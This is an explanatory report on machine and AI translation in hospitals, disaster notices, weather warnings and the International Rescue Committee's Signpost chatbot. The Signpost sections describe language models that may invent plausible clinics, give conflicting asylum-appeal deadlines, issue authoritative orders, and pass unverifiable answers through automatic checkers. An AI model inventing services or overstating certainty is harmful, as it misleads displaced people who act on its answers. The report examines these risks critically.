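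The researchers tested whether software could identify which of the 30 reports read by all eight radiologists needed review. They tried several automatic scores and two language models used as judges. The results ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thirty reports is a small sample, but German and English are two of the easiest languages for such tools.

Seibold and colleagues also found that the radiologists mostly agreed on which words to change but agreed very little on how bad a translation was overall. Percentages for potential harm are based on overall ratings like these, so a difference of a few percentage points between two studies means little.

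### Errors that could injure someone

The dangerous mistakes in these studies fall into a few groups, and most have an equivalent in the nurse's message:

| Error | Hospital example | "Do not drink from the well. Mix one sachet in one litre of boiled water." |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed instruction | "Hold" the medicine became "keep taking" it | "Drink from the well" |
| Dose | A Chinese line kept "5 mg" but lost the name of the drug, Valium | One sachet in ten litres |
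| Timing or order | Advice to seek help at once for confusion merged with a visit "tomorrow" | Mix first, then boil, which leaves the drink saltier |
| Body part | A finger or toe joint became the joint at the base of a toe | No body part, but "well" could become "spring" |
| Wrong or invented word | "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry" | Washing powder in place of the sachet |
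| Missing text | An asthma plan lost the line about taking rescue medicine | The first sentence disappears |

People make these mistakes too. Taira once overheard a doctor tell a patient about a liver problem, and a relative who was interpreting called it a kidney problem, according to *Google Translate for ED Discharge Instructions 'Not Ready for Prime Time'* (2021).

Reversed instructions are probably not the most common kind of translation error. When Seibold and colleagues sorted the errors of several systems, they found mistakes in terms, abbreviations and anatomy more often than mistakes in negation. But a patient may notice a wrong term, such as "poetry" on a surgical leaflet, more easily than a reversed instruction such as "keep taking your kidney medicine", which a doctor might well write.

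The nurse can lower some of these risks before she translates anything. Khoong and colleagues advise clinicians to check their spelling and avoid complicated grammar, jargon and colloquial English. "Stop taking the kidney medicine" leaves much less room for error than "hold". Her message is already plain, although she may want to replace "sachet" with the name printed on the packet. There is separate evidence on whether she could catch an error by having the software translate its output back into English.

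### The American rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that take federal money. Its regulations allow hospitals to use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result when accuracy is essential, when the text is complex, non-literal or technical, or when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care (Martos et al.). Wu and colleagues still described this requirement as current in April 2026.

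Nearly every discharge instruction meets at least one of these conditions, and the message about the well would too. In effect, the rule requires post-editing, and the results from Brewster and colleagues suggest that it should.

Brewster and colleagues think that unreviewed translation may be acceptable for low-risk tasks, such as scheduling appointments, in languages that have passed strict tests. Khoong's figures are a reason to be careful even with these tasks, because 5% of Spanish and 12% of Chinese translations of sentences about follow-up care were potentially harmful, higher rates than for sentences explaining the diagnosis.

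The rule leaves much of the practical work to hospitals. In *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) propose a plan for making reviewed machine translation part of hospital routine. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* reports their view that Section 1557 is the only federal guidance on the subject. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation usually takes days, by which time the patient has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their instructions in that language. Most of the others presumably received instructions in English, so there was no machine translation to review.

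### From a hospital to a field clinic

Of the hospital findings, the differences between languages apply best to disaster zones. Aid workers need Somali, Amharic, Tigrinya and Haitian Creole, and human reviewers found serious problems in the translations for all four. A clinic can rely on a current language model with some confidence for written instructions in Spanish, but there is no such evidence for Somali, and no published test covers most of the smaller languages.

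Nearly all the studies tested translation from English. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026) is a rare exception. A Chinese medical team in Myanmar or a French-speaking one in Chad would use language pairs that this research hardly covers. Many responders also write in English as a second language and in a hurry. In Khoong's study, spelling and grammar errors were the strongest predictor of inaccurate translation.

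Hospital patients have more ways to recover from a mistake in their instructions than people in a disaster zone. Taira and colleagues recommend giving patients the English sheet, having a telephone interpreter go through it, and asking the patients to explain it back. Patients who are confused later can usually ask an English-speaking neighbour or call a number. In a flooded town the phones may be down, and a family that can't read will hear the instructions only once. Patients in a cholera outbreak are also much closer to death than a child going home from a ward in Boston, so a wrong dose or a lack of instructions is more likely to kill them.

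Clinics need to translate speech as well as written instructions. The doctor who treated Ramirez misunderstood what the family told him, and a medic in a tent has to take a history before giving any advice. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a speech app on scripted English–Spanish consultations with ear, nose and throat doctors. The app almost matched certified interpreters for meaning, scoring 4.70 out of 5 against 4.82, but did much worse for fluency, at 3.72 against 4.86. The test used controlled recordings in Spanish. Singh and colleagues expect background noise, accents and unfinished sentences to cause errors in real use, and all three are common in field clinics.

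*Language Translation Apps in Health Care Settings* describes an earlier test of Google Translate in a simulated conversation between an anaesthetist and a Mandarin-speaking patient. The app correctly translated 72% of the English phrases and 67% of the Mandarin ones, and did better when people spoke slowly in short, simple phrases.

Comparing the software with professional translators also makes it look worse than it would in a place without translators. Martos and colleagues gave the worst possible score, for harming the patient, to the asthma plan that was missing its line about rescue medicine. By the same measure, a sheet in English would fail a Somali-speaking family on every line. In a 2019 University of California article by Kurtzman, Khoong similarly called Google Translate "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all".

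Garbled or missing lines are no worse than having no translation, provided that the family can tell something is missing. A clear but wrong instruction, such as "keep taking the kidney medicine", is worse than no translation because a patient has every reason to follow it. The Seattle figure of 92% for Somali combines both kinds of error, as do most of the other rates, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a Somali family would be better off without the sheet. A reviewer in the field could collect that number quite easily by marking whether each error would confuse the reader or be followed.

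## Official warnings and aid notices: Alaska and the US emergency services

A translated government notice goes to a whole region at once, while a hospital gives its instructions to one family at a time. Often nobody in the office that publishes the notice can read the translation.

In September 2022 the remnants of Typhoon Merbok flooded Alaska's west coast. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps people pay for repairs after US disasters, hired Accent on Languages, a company in Berkeley, California, to translate news releases and instructions for claiming aid into Yugtun and Iñupiaq. About 10,000 people in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta learn Yugtun, also called Central Yup'ik, before English, and about 3,000 people further north speak Iñupiaq.

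### Nonsense in the aid notices

The company's translations were gibberish. *'Your husband is a polar bear, skinny'* (Thiessen, 2023), an Associated Press report named after one of the lines, quotes another: "Tomorrow he will go hunting very early, and will (bring) nothing." KYUK, the public radio station in Bethel, broke the story in *Lost in translation* (2023). In one release, the Yup'ik for "State News Desk" meant "the dog ran farther off from the curtain". A passage about the Small Business Administration, a federal lender, became a remark about drawing a line on the ice.

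Gary Holton, a linguist who had spent 20 years documenting Alaska's Native languages, traced the words to interviews about daily life that Ekaterina Rubtsova conducted on Russia's Chukotka Peninsula in the 1940s. The Alaska Native Language Center had put her texts on its website, and somebody had copied phrases from them and scattered them through FEMA's documents. At least one Iñupiaq brochure used the script of Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, and two Inuktitut speakers could not understand it either. The documents predated ChatGPT, and the company's chief executive, Caroline Lee, never explained how the errors happened.

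Speakers discovered the problem by reading the documents. Julia Jimmie, who translates for KYUK and grew up speaking Yugtun, could not understand them. Speakers from Nelson Island and Chevak told the station that the text was not in their dialects, and speakers of Siberian Yupik could not follow it. Tara Sweeney, whose great-grandfather invented the Iñupiaq alphabet, noticed the letter "e", which Iñupiaq does not use.

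Tom Kempton, a FEMA spokesman who knew neither language, told KYUK that he had been suspicious from the beginning because the Iñupiaq texts looked like hieroglyphics to him. Some of the work arrived up to two weeks late. FEMA still put the documents on its website and sent them to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. In October, congressional staff received the Iñupiaq version at the largest annual gathering of Alaska Natives and told FEMA about the errors. The agency took the documents down, hired an Alaska-based company and, in January 2023, ended the original contract.

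The order was valued at $27,800, which early reports wrongly gave as the cost. According to High Country News, Lee said that FEMA had paid $5,116.41 and that her company had refunded $3,385.13, the share for the two Alaskan languages.

FEMA said no one had lost aid because of the errors, and a state official said they had caused no delays. By January 2023 FEMA had approved about 1,300 people, in an area where the storm may have affected 21,000. These figures don't show how many people gave up or never applied. That number may well be small, because people could also register in person or by phone and, as Holton told the Associated Press, many residents are bilingual enough to struggle through the English.

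### Nobody checked the contractor

No published account mentions anyone who knew the languages reading the documents before they went out, although FEMA had paid a professional translation company, which most people would consider safer than free software. Kristi Cruz, a lawyer at the Northwest Justice Project, told High Country News that agencies like to buy translation for all their languages from one supplier. Such work has no formal certification system, and agency staff rarely check it. FEMA slides on Indigenous languages mention a bulk contract with language vendors and, on the next line, "issues of timeliness and quality control".

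There are reasons to doubt the claim by FEMA's tribal affairs advocate, Kelbie Kennedy, in KTOO's *Company to refund FEMA for botched Yup’ik and Iñupiaq translations*, that the mistake was "not a systemic issue". Another federal body, the Election Assistance Commission, published a ballot registration form in Siberian Yupik that was supposed to be in Yugtun, which has ten times as many speakers. In 2023 the civil rights office of FEMA's parent department began investigating whether the agency's work with Alaska's Indigenous communities had systemic problems. Alaska Public Media's *FEMA under investigation after 'unintelligible' Merbok relief information* (2023) found that FEMA had opened nearly $480,000 in other contracts with Accent on Languages since September 2022, although the agency had told KYUK that it no longer worked with the company.

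An AI translation would have been safer than the unread professional one if Jimmie had read it first. The errors in the professional translation were so obvious that she would have caught them easily. But a fluent notice with the wrong deadline would have looked fine to her unless she compared it with the English.

### Yup'ik and AI after Typhoon Halong

In October 2025 the remnants of Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people in the same region and killed at least one. On 21 October, the day before the federal disaster declaration, the Minneapolis company Prisma International advertised for translators of Yup'ik, Iñupiaq and other Alaska Native languages.

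High Country News reported that Prisma had contracted with FEMA more than 30 times and that its website described tools combining AI with human expertise. The advertisement asked translators to use a computer-assisted translation tool. Some of these tools only suggest stored translations, while others have a machine write the first draft. Prisma did not respond to the magazine's repeated calls and emails, so it is unclear which kind the company meant. Its website says clients can use only human translators and that a responsible-use policy covers its AI, but the policy's details are not readily available.

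FEMA would not say whether it planned to hire Prisma in Alaska, though a Prisma representative had contacted several Yup'ik speakers and described the company to them as a FEMA contractor. FEMA did say that it now uses only Alaska-based vendors for Alaska Native languages and requires a second review of every translation. Those rules directly address the 2022 failure, and the first would seem to exclude Prisma, which is based in Minneapolis. FEMA did not directly answer questions about its policy on AI, and there is no public evidence that anyone issued a machine translation in Yup'ik after the storm. The Alaska Bar Association's *Legal Resources for Those Impacted By Typhoon Halong* (2026) lists Yup'ik interpreters at FEMA's Alaska call centre for 13 hours a week.

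Jimmie, one of the speakers Prisma contacted, doubted that AI could manage Yup'ik. She wrote that nobody can build a Yup'ik word correctly without understanding the subject. A single Yup'ik word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. For example, "tuntussuqatarniksaitengqiggtuq" means "he had not yet said again that he was going to hunt reindeer", and the "not yet" is only a few letters in the middle. TICO-19 does not include Yup'ik, so the large 2026 comparison of translation systems has no score for it, and there is far less Yup'ik text to train on than Somali or Amharic. Sally Samson, a professor of Yup'ik language and culture in Fairbanks, also expected AI to miss the respect that speakers show in how they address elders.

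Other experts worried about who would own the language data. Translators who correct a machine's drafts may be producing training text that a company could use without them. Crystal Hill-Pennington, who advises Alaska tribes on law, objected to outside companies gathering a community's knowledge and profiting from it without keeping the community involved. In an earlier case, the Standing Rock Sioux council voted in 2022 to banish a non-profit that had recorded Lakota elders, copyrighted the material and tried to sell it back in textbooks. The reuse of Rubtsova's recordings in FEMA's notices is a cruder example. But Indigenous software developers are building their own language tools. In *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* (Smiley, 2025), Annie Rosenthal, who wrote the High Country News article on Prisma, said many experts were excited about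 AI's potential to preserve endangered languages.

### Machine-translated weather warnings

Weather bulletins repeat a small vocabulary and go out of date within hours, so they suit machine translation much better than aid notices do. Ayvazyan and colleagues recount that Canada's Météo system translated forecasts between English and French from 1977 to 2001. According to an early report, it translated about 80% of the material, and human translators handled the rest.

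The US National Weather Service started a pilot with Lilt, an AI translation company, in 2022, according to Axios' *How AI could help translate extreme weather alerts* (2022). Lilt's software replaced manual translation in late 2023. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies translated warnings, told the University of Illinois (2026) that bilingual forecasters used to spend up to an hour on one bulletin. He said the software takes five to seven minutes for some bulletins, with accuracy scores above 95%, a figure that comes from the project itself.

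Spanish-speaking forecasters can check the Spanish translations. But the service also promoted the software as a way to publish in languages that none of its staff could read, without hiring full-time translators. Ayvazyan and colleagues could not tell from the official descriptions whether anyone reviewed those translations. If nobody does, the service has the same gap in checking that FEMA had in 2022, although its software is at least designed to translate.

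GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, sets out what people with limited English can expect:

| Message | Languages |
|---|---|
| Weather service alerts to phones | English and Spanish |
| State and local alerts to phones | Mostly English only, 2019 to 2024 |
| Weather service alerts on TV and radio | Mostly English only |
| Other forecasts, watches and warnings | AI translation into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan, from about a quarter of forecast offices |
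| Ready-made phone alerts, from 2028 | English and 14 others |

GAO criticised the weather service for not setting measurable performance goals for the AI project, and the service's parent agency agreed to write a new plan. Without such goals, it is hard to say how good the Samoan translations must be before the service can rely on them.

The National Weather Service stopped its translations in April 2025. *National Weather Service no longer translating products* (O'Malley, 2025) reported the official explanation that the contract with Lilt had lapsed. Ayvazyan and colleagues point out that the president had made English the country's official language five weeks before the translations stopped, but the weather service did not confirm a connection. On 24 April the service announced that it had reinstated the contract and expected translations to resume by the 28th (Eos, 2025). Grist found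 that staff were still restoring the last few sites a week after the announcement.

The interruption therefore lasted about three weeks. It put the 26 million US residents with limited English, by GAO's count, at risk of missing information. News coverage often cited the 68 million who speak a language other than English, but most of them also speak English. Even for people with limited English, the phone alerts in Spanish were a separate system. The episode does show a weakness of the new arrangement, since an expired software contract could not have stopped forecasters when they translated by hand.

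### How many emergency managers use AI

Nobody has a reliable count of the US emergency managers who use machine translation. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists 136 uses for AI, drawn from in-depth interviews with 32 US emergency managers. The list mixes current uses with ones the managers would like, so it does not show how common any use is. Bansal and colleagues cite that study, and a 2026 paper on emergency alerts that Jen Wilson wrote with two members of their team, as evidence that US crisis managers use machine translation, but they do not estimate how many do.

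Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND identified 1,179 AI products for emergency management from 717 companies, but that many agencies lack the capacity and trust to use such tools responsibly. Public information was among the uses of AI most in demand at Aspen Digital's workshops, according to StateScoop.

Emergency officials probably use generative AI much more than official rules suggest. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most agencies forbid staff to use it, but that experts believe its use is already pervasive in state and local offices. In October 2026, during Hurricane Isaias, a county emergency manager in Alabama had a chatbot draw a map of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of extreme wind, might threaten the coast, and published it. The map was wrong, but the manager could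 not check the meteorology, just as FEMA's staff could not read Yup'ik. A meteorologist noticed the error.

### Whether people trust what AI writes

Bittle writes that AI alerts are appealing because emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave out things the public needs to know. Clearer alerts would still help only if people believed them.

In their earthquake-leaflet experiment, Ayvazyan and colleagues also measured trust. Before the test, the Chinese-speaking students expected ChatGPT to revise translations better than they could, and the Spanish-speaking students expected it to do worse. Afterwards, the two groups' views of ChatGPT were closer together. Their trust did not match the quality of its revisions very well. Of the Spanish speakers who had left "door" uncorrected in their own revisions, at least 30% judged ChatGPT's correct "door frame" unjustified. Many Chinese speakers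 preferred ChatGPT's sentence about doorways, which was smoother but still ambiguous.

The students were trainee translators in a classroom who knew which text came from a machine, so the results are weak evidence of how a family would respond to a flood alert. Similar students also gave different answers in two countries, so a single national figure for trust in AI alerts is hard to apply to another community. Most accepted AI as long as a person revised its work. One Spanish student, recalling the late and vague warnings before the 2024 floods in Valencia, worried that with ChatGPT alone "nobody is really at fault besides whoever wrote the prompt".

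Some of the same researchers had earlier studied health messages in Melbourne's migrant communities. People's distrust of a message depended on who sent it, who passed it on and what kind of language it used, and seldom on whether a machine had translated it. Some minority communities preferred machine translation to an interpreter they did not know. A bad translation would therefore damage people's trust in the authority that sent it more than their trust in software.

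### One notice, many readers

Suppose an app mistranslates the nurse's warning about the well one time in twenty. If she visits 200 households and the app translates the warning again at each one, about ten households will hear the wrong thing. If she prints one translated poster for all of them, the average number misinformed is still ten, but there is a 19 in 20 chance that every household reads the right instruction and a 1 in 20 chance that every household reads the wrong one.

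An error on a poster is even more dangerous than one made on the doorstep. When a nurse speaks to a family, a puzzled face may prompt the nurse to try again, and neighbours may correct a family who misheard. If a poster is wrong, the neighbours have read the same mistake and will confirm it. Readers have nobody on the spot to ask, and a Yup'ik speaker who phones about a notice may reach an official who speaks only English.

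The poster is also far easier to check than 200 doorstep conversations, which nobody can check in advance. One speaker of the language can compare two sentences with the English in a minute and protect 200 households. FEMA had only about half a dozen documents, and thousands of people in the region could have read them.

A failed notice also affects the next one. Jimmie said the 2022 texts made her think that "someone somewhere thought that nobody spoke or understood our language anymore". Sweeney's mother had been beaten at school for speaking her language. Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer people read FEMA's later notices, but when Halong came, FEMA and anyone working for it had to recruit translators from the same small community.

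### Compared with sending nothing

Axios reports that gaps in translated alerts have also led to missed evacuations, injuries and deaths. State and local phone alerts, which may carry evacuation orders, go out mostly in English. In its work on Colorado's alert systems, the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) found that local authorities often lack the money, staff or training to do better.

But other language help is sometimes available. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of machine translation for text messages to the US emergency number 911, criticises the habit of comparing such tools with no language help at all, when the legal standard is a qualified interpreter. In that case, a local news report suggested that the tool would replace interpreters, although the service meant it as an extra option. In Alaska, the alternative to Accent on Languages was an Alaska-based company,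 which FEMA hired within months.

The balance between delay and error depends on the language, the hazard and the time available. For a hurricane advisory in Spanish, the software is good and forecasters can read the result, so the three-week pause probably did more harm than translation errors would have. For a tornado, there may be no time for anyone to read a new translation, so a fixed phrase is best. The templates due in 2028 use fixed phrases, and the Federal Register (2025) lists two versions each for tornadoes and flash floods, one for advance notice and one for the highest threat. They will not cover every local instruction, such as which road out of town is still open.

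Sending a machine translation that no speaker has read is easiest to defend for such an instruction when water is rising, the software handles the language well, and the English version goes out beside it. In a language like Yup'ik, a short alert that gives only the hazard, the place and a phone number is less likely to contain a harmful mistake than a full set of directions. Aid notices are less urgent, because people usually have weeks to apply. FEMA's translations were already up to two weeks late, and taking another hour to have a Yup'ik speaker in Bethel read them would have delayed applicants very little.

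## Chatbots that answer displaced people's questions: the International Rescue Committee

FEMA's contractor only had to translate notices that officials had already written, but a chatbot that answers questions must also work out the answer. If a displaced mother asks where her baby can see a doctor, the chatbot has to find a clinic that exists, is open and will treat the baby, and then describe it correctly in her language.

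The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation for refugees and other people in crisis, has used language models to answer displaced people's questions since 2024, mainly in its information service, Signpost. It launched Signpost in 2015 with another aid organisation, Mercy Corps (Pierluigi, de France and Weiss, 2026, *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities*).

### What people ask

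Signpost's local teams publish articles about services and rules, and moderators answer individual messages. Many moderators are displaced people. Maryam, a moderator for Signpost's Italian service, has faced the same problems as her clients. She told the International Rescue Committee that people can write to the service in six languages.

Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026) gives three typical questions: where to sleep tonight, how to see a doctor and where to find the next meal. Other people need documents such as a passport. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) includes an example from the IRC in which a woman from El Salvador is crossing Mexico with her son and needs shelter and services for him. The bot replies with a list of nearby providers.

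Signpost has reached 20 million people, but only about 591,000 of them, or 3%, got one-to-one help from a moderator, according to Jeannie Annan (2026), the IRC's chief research and innovation officer, in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*. The International Rescue Committee says research showed that this personal help made the difference, but it was hard to expand, so the organisation began testing AI.

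The IRC uses chatbots for less urgent work too. ALMA helps newcomers to the United States with documents, jobs and services. aprendIA coaches teachers over WhatsApp in north-east Nigeria, where it has grown from about 400 teachers to 4,700. Annan estimates that it costs $0.20 per child reached, but that figure doesn't measure whether the children learn more.

### How a message becomes a draft answer

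Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes the original design with the example of Abbas, a 29-year-old in Baghdad who wants to know how to get a passport. A program first works out what kind of help he wants and picks out the search terms "get", "passport" and "iraq". It turns them into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Signpost has already done the same with its service maps and nearly 30,000 articles, so the program can look for the closest match. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

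similarity = (q · a) / (|q| × |a|)

Here q is the question's vector and a is an article's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is near 1 when the two texts are about the same thing and near 0 when they are unrelated.

The program then sends the best-matching passages to a language model, along with Abbas's question and 166 standing rules. One rule requires the model to answer only from Signpost's material and otherwise explain the limits of what it knows. A second, smaller model checks the reply against 58 more rules and rewrites anything that breaks them. In the IRC's pilot, a moderator read the draft before it was sent.

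Engineers call this approach retrieval-augmented generation. The model is less likely than an ordinary chatbot to invent information because it has a real article to work from. But it receives the 166 rules as text and may fail to follow one. Cosine similarity can identify an article about passports but cannot detect that the passport office has been destroyed. The published examples of the 58 rules mostly concern values such as avoiding discrimination and violence, and none would catch a wrong street number.

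### The six-month pilot

Before letting the assistant deal with clients, the IRC ran it for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Moderators and protection officers, the staff who handle abuse and other threats to people's safety, scored its answers. These are the main published results:

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that met the standards | 52% early on, 77% later | IRC |
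| Speed | Staff reported working about 70% faster | IRC |
| Answers approved, edited or rejected | Not given | – |
| Languages | 11, with no separate scores | The Star |
| Faults found by reviewers | Orders in an authoritative tone | Signpost |
| Cost per answer | Not given | – |

Every figure comes from the IRC, whose own staff scored the answers. Annan does not report how many answers they scored. The rise from 52% to 77% could reflect better software, better articles or scorers getting used to the bot's style.

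The pass rate also doesn't directly measure accuracy. Scorers judged whether an answer was safe, centred on the client, and "trauma-informed", meaning that it used suitably supportive language. Signpost considered scoring accuracy separately but decided that these criteria partly covered it. A moderator who knew that a clinic had closed would presumably fail an answer recommending it, but one who didn't know could pass it for its kind tone. Some of the 23% of answers that failed may have been accurate but cold, so readers can't tell from the pass rate how many answers were dangerous.

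The IRC describes the speed gain as a nearly 70% rise in productivity. At that rate, an answer that used to take six minutes takes about three and a half. Some of the saving surely comes from not having to type, but some may come from reading less carefully, as probably happened with the post-edited Somali hospital instructions.

Even if the whole gain is real, it is small compared with Signpost's goal. In announcing its AI lab, Signpost estimated that it reached 3% of the world's displaced people and set a three-year target of 50%, about 17 times as many. Moderators working 70% faster can answer only 1.7 times as many people. The comparison is rough, because most people use Signpost without writing to a moderator. But if the IRC wants to give personal answers at anything near that scale, it can't have a person read every draft.

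### Answers that no moderator reads first

In an earlier FAQ, Signpost called AI chatbots "insufficient" for the complex needs of the people it serves and doubted that it could ensure the bots did no harm. By early 2025, it was planning a "go/no-go" test to decide when a bot could answer people directly, and an automatic scoring tool meant to cut human evaluation time by 80%.

The IRC has since let AI agents deal directly with users in some places, and has piloted them in eight countries. Cisco, which has funded Signpost since its earliest days, described the current system in November 2026. An agent labels the topic of each message in a shared queue and assesses the risk. It answers some questions itself, sometimes flagging the conversation for a person to review later, and leaves cases that look too sensitive to a caseworker. The IRC's team first ran simulations and red teaming, in which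 testers try to make a system misbehave, but Cisco's account doesn't include the results.

Moderators who review drafts can catch a wrong address before it goes out, but if they review conversations that evening, a family may have set off before they can send a correction. The change may still be right, because an immediate answer about opening hours is more useful than a checked one two days later. But the 77% figure is for the older system, and neither the IRC nor Cisco gives a pass rate for agents that answer people directly.

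The International Rescue Committee (IRC) counted nearly a dozen AI initiatives in July 2026 and 20 by November. data.org's *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a funder's page about the Signpost work, reports 9,202 people served and eight added languages, including Hausa, Pashto, Dari and Haitian Creole. In mid-2026 the best systems produced only borderline translations into Hausa and Pashto, so translation could introduce errors into an answer drawn from a correct Signpost article.

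### An invented clinic and an appeal deadline

If the search finds nothing about clinics in a particular town, the model is supposed to report that, but it may instead make up a clinic with a plausible name and street. A moderator who lives in the town would catch the error, but one covering the whole country might not. Signpost planned to track how often searches returned nothing, which would be a good way to find the towns where the model is most likely to invent clinics.

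Errors caused by a changed border rule are harder to catch. The software can find the right article, summarise it faithfully and name its source, but still give a wrong answer because the government changed the rule the day before. Naming the source makes the answer more convincing, and the moderator will spot the mistake only if she has heard about the change.

The best independent evidence on legal questions comes from Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study for Mozilla. They wrote 30 questions of the kind that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, and put them to three models in English and Farsi. A Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues rated the answers from 1 to 5:

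| Model | Answers in English | Answers in Farsi |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 |

All three models did worse in Farsi, but the study used only one rater and 30 questions, so the smaller gaps may mean little. Companies have since released better models. The study did not test Signpost, and the models it tested had no library of articles to draw on.

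In one question, an Iranian in Milan whose asylum claim had failed asked how many days were left to appeal. The models answered around 15 or 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers did not always agree. If the limit is 15 days, someone who believes it is 30 could lose the right to appeal.

Pakzad and Nissani also tested three automatic checkers on the answers. One, FlowJudge, approved an answer about the appeal as factual, although it could not look up Italian law. Another, Glider, graded the answers twice, once with its instructions in English and once in Farsi. The two grades differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for between 22 and 32 of each model's 60 answers. Signpost's own checker may be better than these, but the results are a reason to worry about replacing human evaluation with software.

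### What a moderator might notice

Some answers are accurate but dangerous for the person asking. Telling a tourist who has lost a passport to contact the embassy is sensible, but Pakzad and Nissani point out that the same advice could expose a political asylum seeker to persecution, arrest or deportation.

Suppose a woman asks how to replace her passport because her husband is keeping the old one. The search terms would be much like Abbas's, and an accurate answer would list the forms and the fee. An experienced moderator would also notice that her husband is keeping her passport and ask whether she was safe. The IRC has trained its agents to recognise signs of distress and pass such conversations to a person, but there is no published figure for how many they miss. These misses are especially hard to count because a woman who gets only an answer about fees may never write again.

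Signpost's protection officers also found that the bot was telling people what to do in an authoritative tone, so Signpost added a scoring criterion to discourage this. Signpost was right to take the tone seriously, because bad advice is harder to question when it is phrased as an order, and "Go to the police" can be bad advice for someone without papers.

### Why the list goes out of date fastest at the start

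In a settled refugee community, a list of clinics can stay mostly accurate for months. After an earthquake, clinics collapse or move into tents, shelters fill by evening, and foreign field hospitals open in football grounds. The staff who would normally update the list may be searching for their own relatives.

As a hypothetical example, if a tenth of the still-correct entries became wrong each day, only about 48% (0.9⁷) of the original list would still be right after a week. The first week is also when most people need the list and have the least time to check it.

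In a new emergency there may be no list of checked articles for a chatbot to use. *Navigating Humanitarian AI* (Cole, 2024) describes a trial chatbot on the legal rights of refugees in Turkey. Cole built it with a student volunteer and $2,000 in Amazon cloud credit, but its legal information came from work that two refugee organisations had been doing together since 2014. A good team can build the software in days, as happened with the Myanmar translator, but writing and checking the articles takes far longer.

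In the first week, an assistant is safest with questions whose answers don't change, such as how to treat a burn or mix rehydration salts, if someone has checked the text. It is least reliable on where to go, so answers about places should include the time when a person last confirmed them.

Other kinds of AI could help keep the list current. DISHA, a UN initiative, finds damaged buildings by comparing satellite images from before and after disasters such as the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). Moderators could use a map of the damage to decide which clinics to phone first, though it can't show whether a clinic that is still standing has any doctors.

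### Bots that only send approved messages

Solidarités International, a French aid organisation, chose not to use generative AI to answer its users in Lebanon. Its SOLIS bot has a menu that leads people to messages staff have written and approved. The American Red Cross's chatbot, Clara, works similarly.

A menu can't make up a clinic that doesn't exist, though it can't understand unexpected questions either. Pierluigi and colleagues report that many SOLIS users preferred the bot to human staff on certain topics. Users seem to value a simple menu for reasons similar to those often given for using language models, such as patience and privacy. For a team with a few dozen checked answers and no time to test, a menu is probably the better choice. Its messages can still go out of date, but staff can correct 40 messages much faster than 30,000 articles.

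### The dispute over AI in aid

Annan argues that falling budgets have made AI a moral necessity. She writes that aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024, while almost 260 million people need help and clinics are closing. Her strongest evidence is the pilot, including its failures. When the assistant fell short on nearly one answer in four, the IRC kept a person in charge of every reply and did not let the model handle the most sensitive questions. Annan insists that people in crisis should never be "anyone's test case", since they have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors.

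Refusing to build humanitarian chatbots wouldn't keep AI out of aid. Pakzad and Nissani note that displaced people already ask ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sensitive questions, including some they hesitate to ask a humanitarian chatbot. Hezron Ochiel examined 1,083 citations that four general chatbots gave when answering humanitarian questions about ten African countries. Only 5.5% came from organisations based in the country concerned, and 68.8% came from the UN or other multilateral bodies, according to allAfrica's *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (2026). UN reports often draw on local staff, so they may contain more local knowledge than their source implies. Still, a service with articles written by people in the area should have better information about which shelters have room.

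Mukesh Kapila, a former head of UN operations in Sudan, is much more sceptical in The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026). He cites OECD figures showing that official humanitarian aid fell 36% in 2025, to $15 billion. He estimates that about 60% of aid work is physical and that AI might replace only a tenth of the total effort. If aid work fell in line with funding, from 100 units to 64, and AI then did a tenth of the work, the same staff could deliver about 71 units, a useful gain but still far short of 100. Kapila does not show how he reached his estimates, and AI could replace much more than a tenth of office work such as answering questions.

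He also argues that software can't make the moral choices in aid. When there is too little food, somebody has to decide who goes without, and people disagree about what is fair. A model trained on past decisions may learn to give a crisis low priority because donors neglected it. This is a strong argument against letting AI ration food. It applies less to Signpost, which mostly tells people where to find help. But an agent that decides which messages wait for a caseworker is also rationing caseworkers' time, and models can sort messages badly, as the gas leak test showed.

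Pierluigi and colleagues worry that people will get second-class help. When a chatbot becomes the main way to reach an aid organisation, they write, access to a machine can become "the condition for listening". They want people to still be able to reach a human worker whenever a request concerns a right, protection or a sensitive situation. They also warn of "participation washing", where an organisation collects people's views through a modern interface and then ignores them. Another of their concerns is "technocolonialism", the title of a 2024 book by Mirca Madianou.

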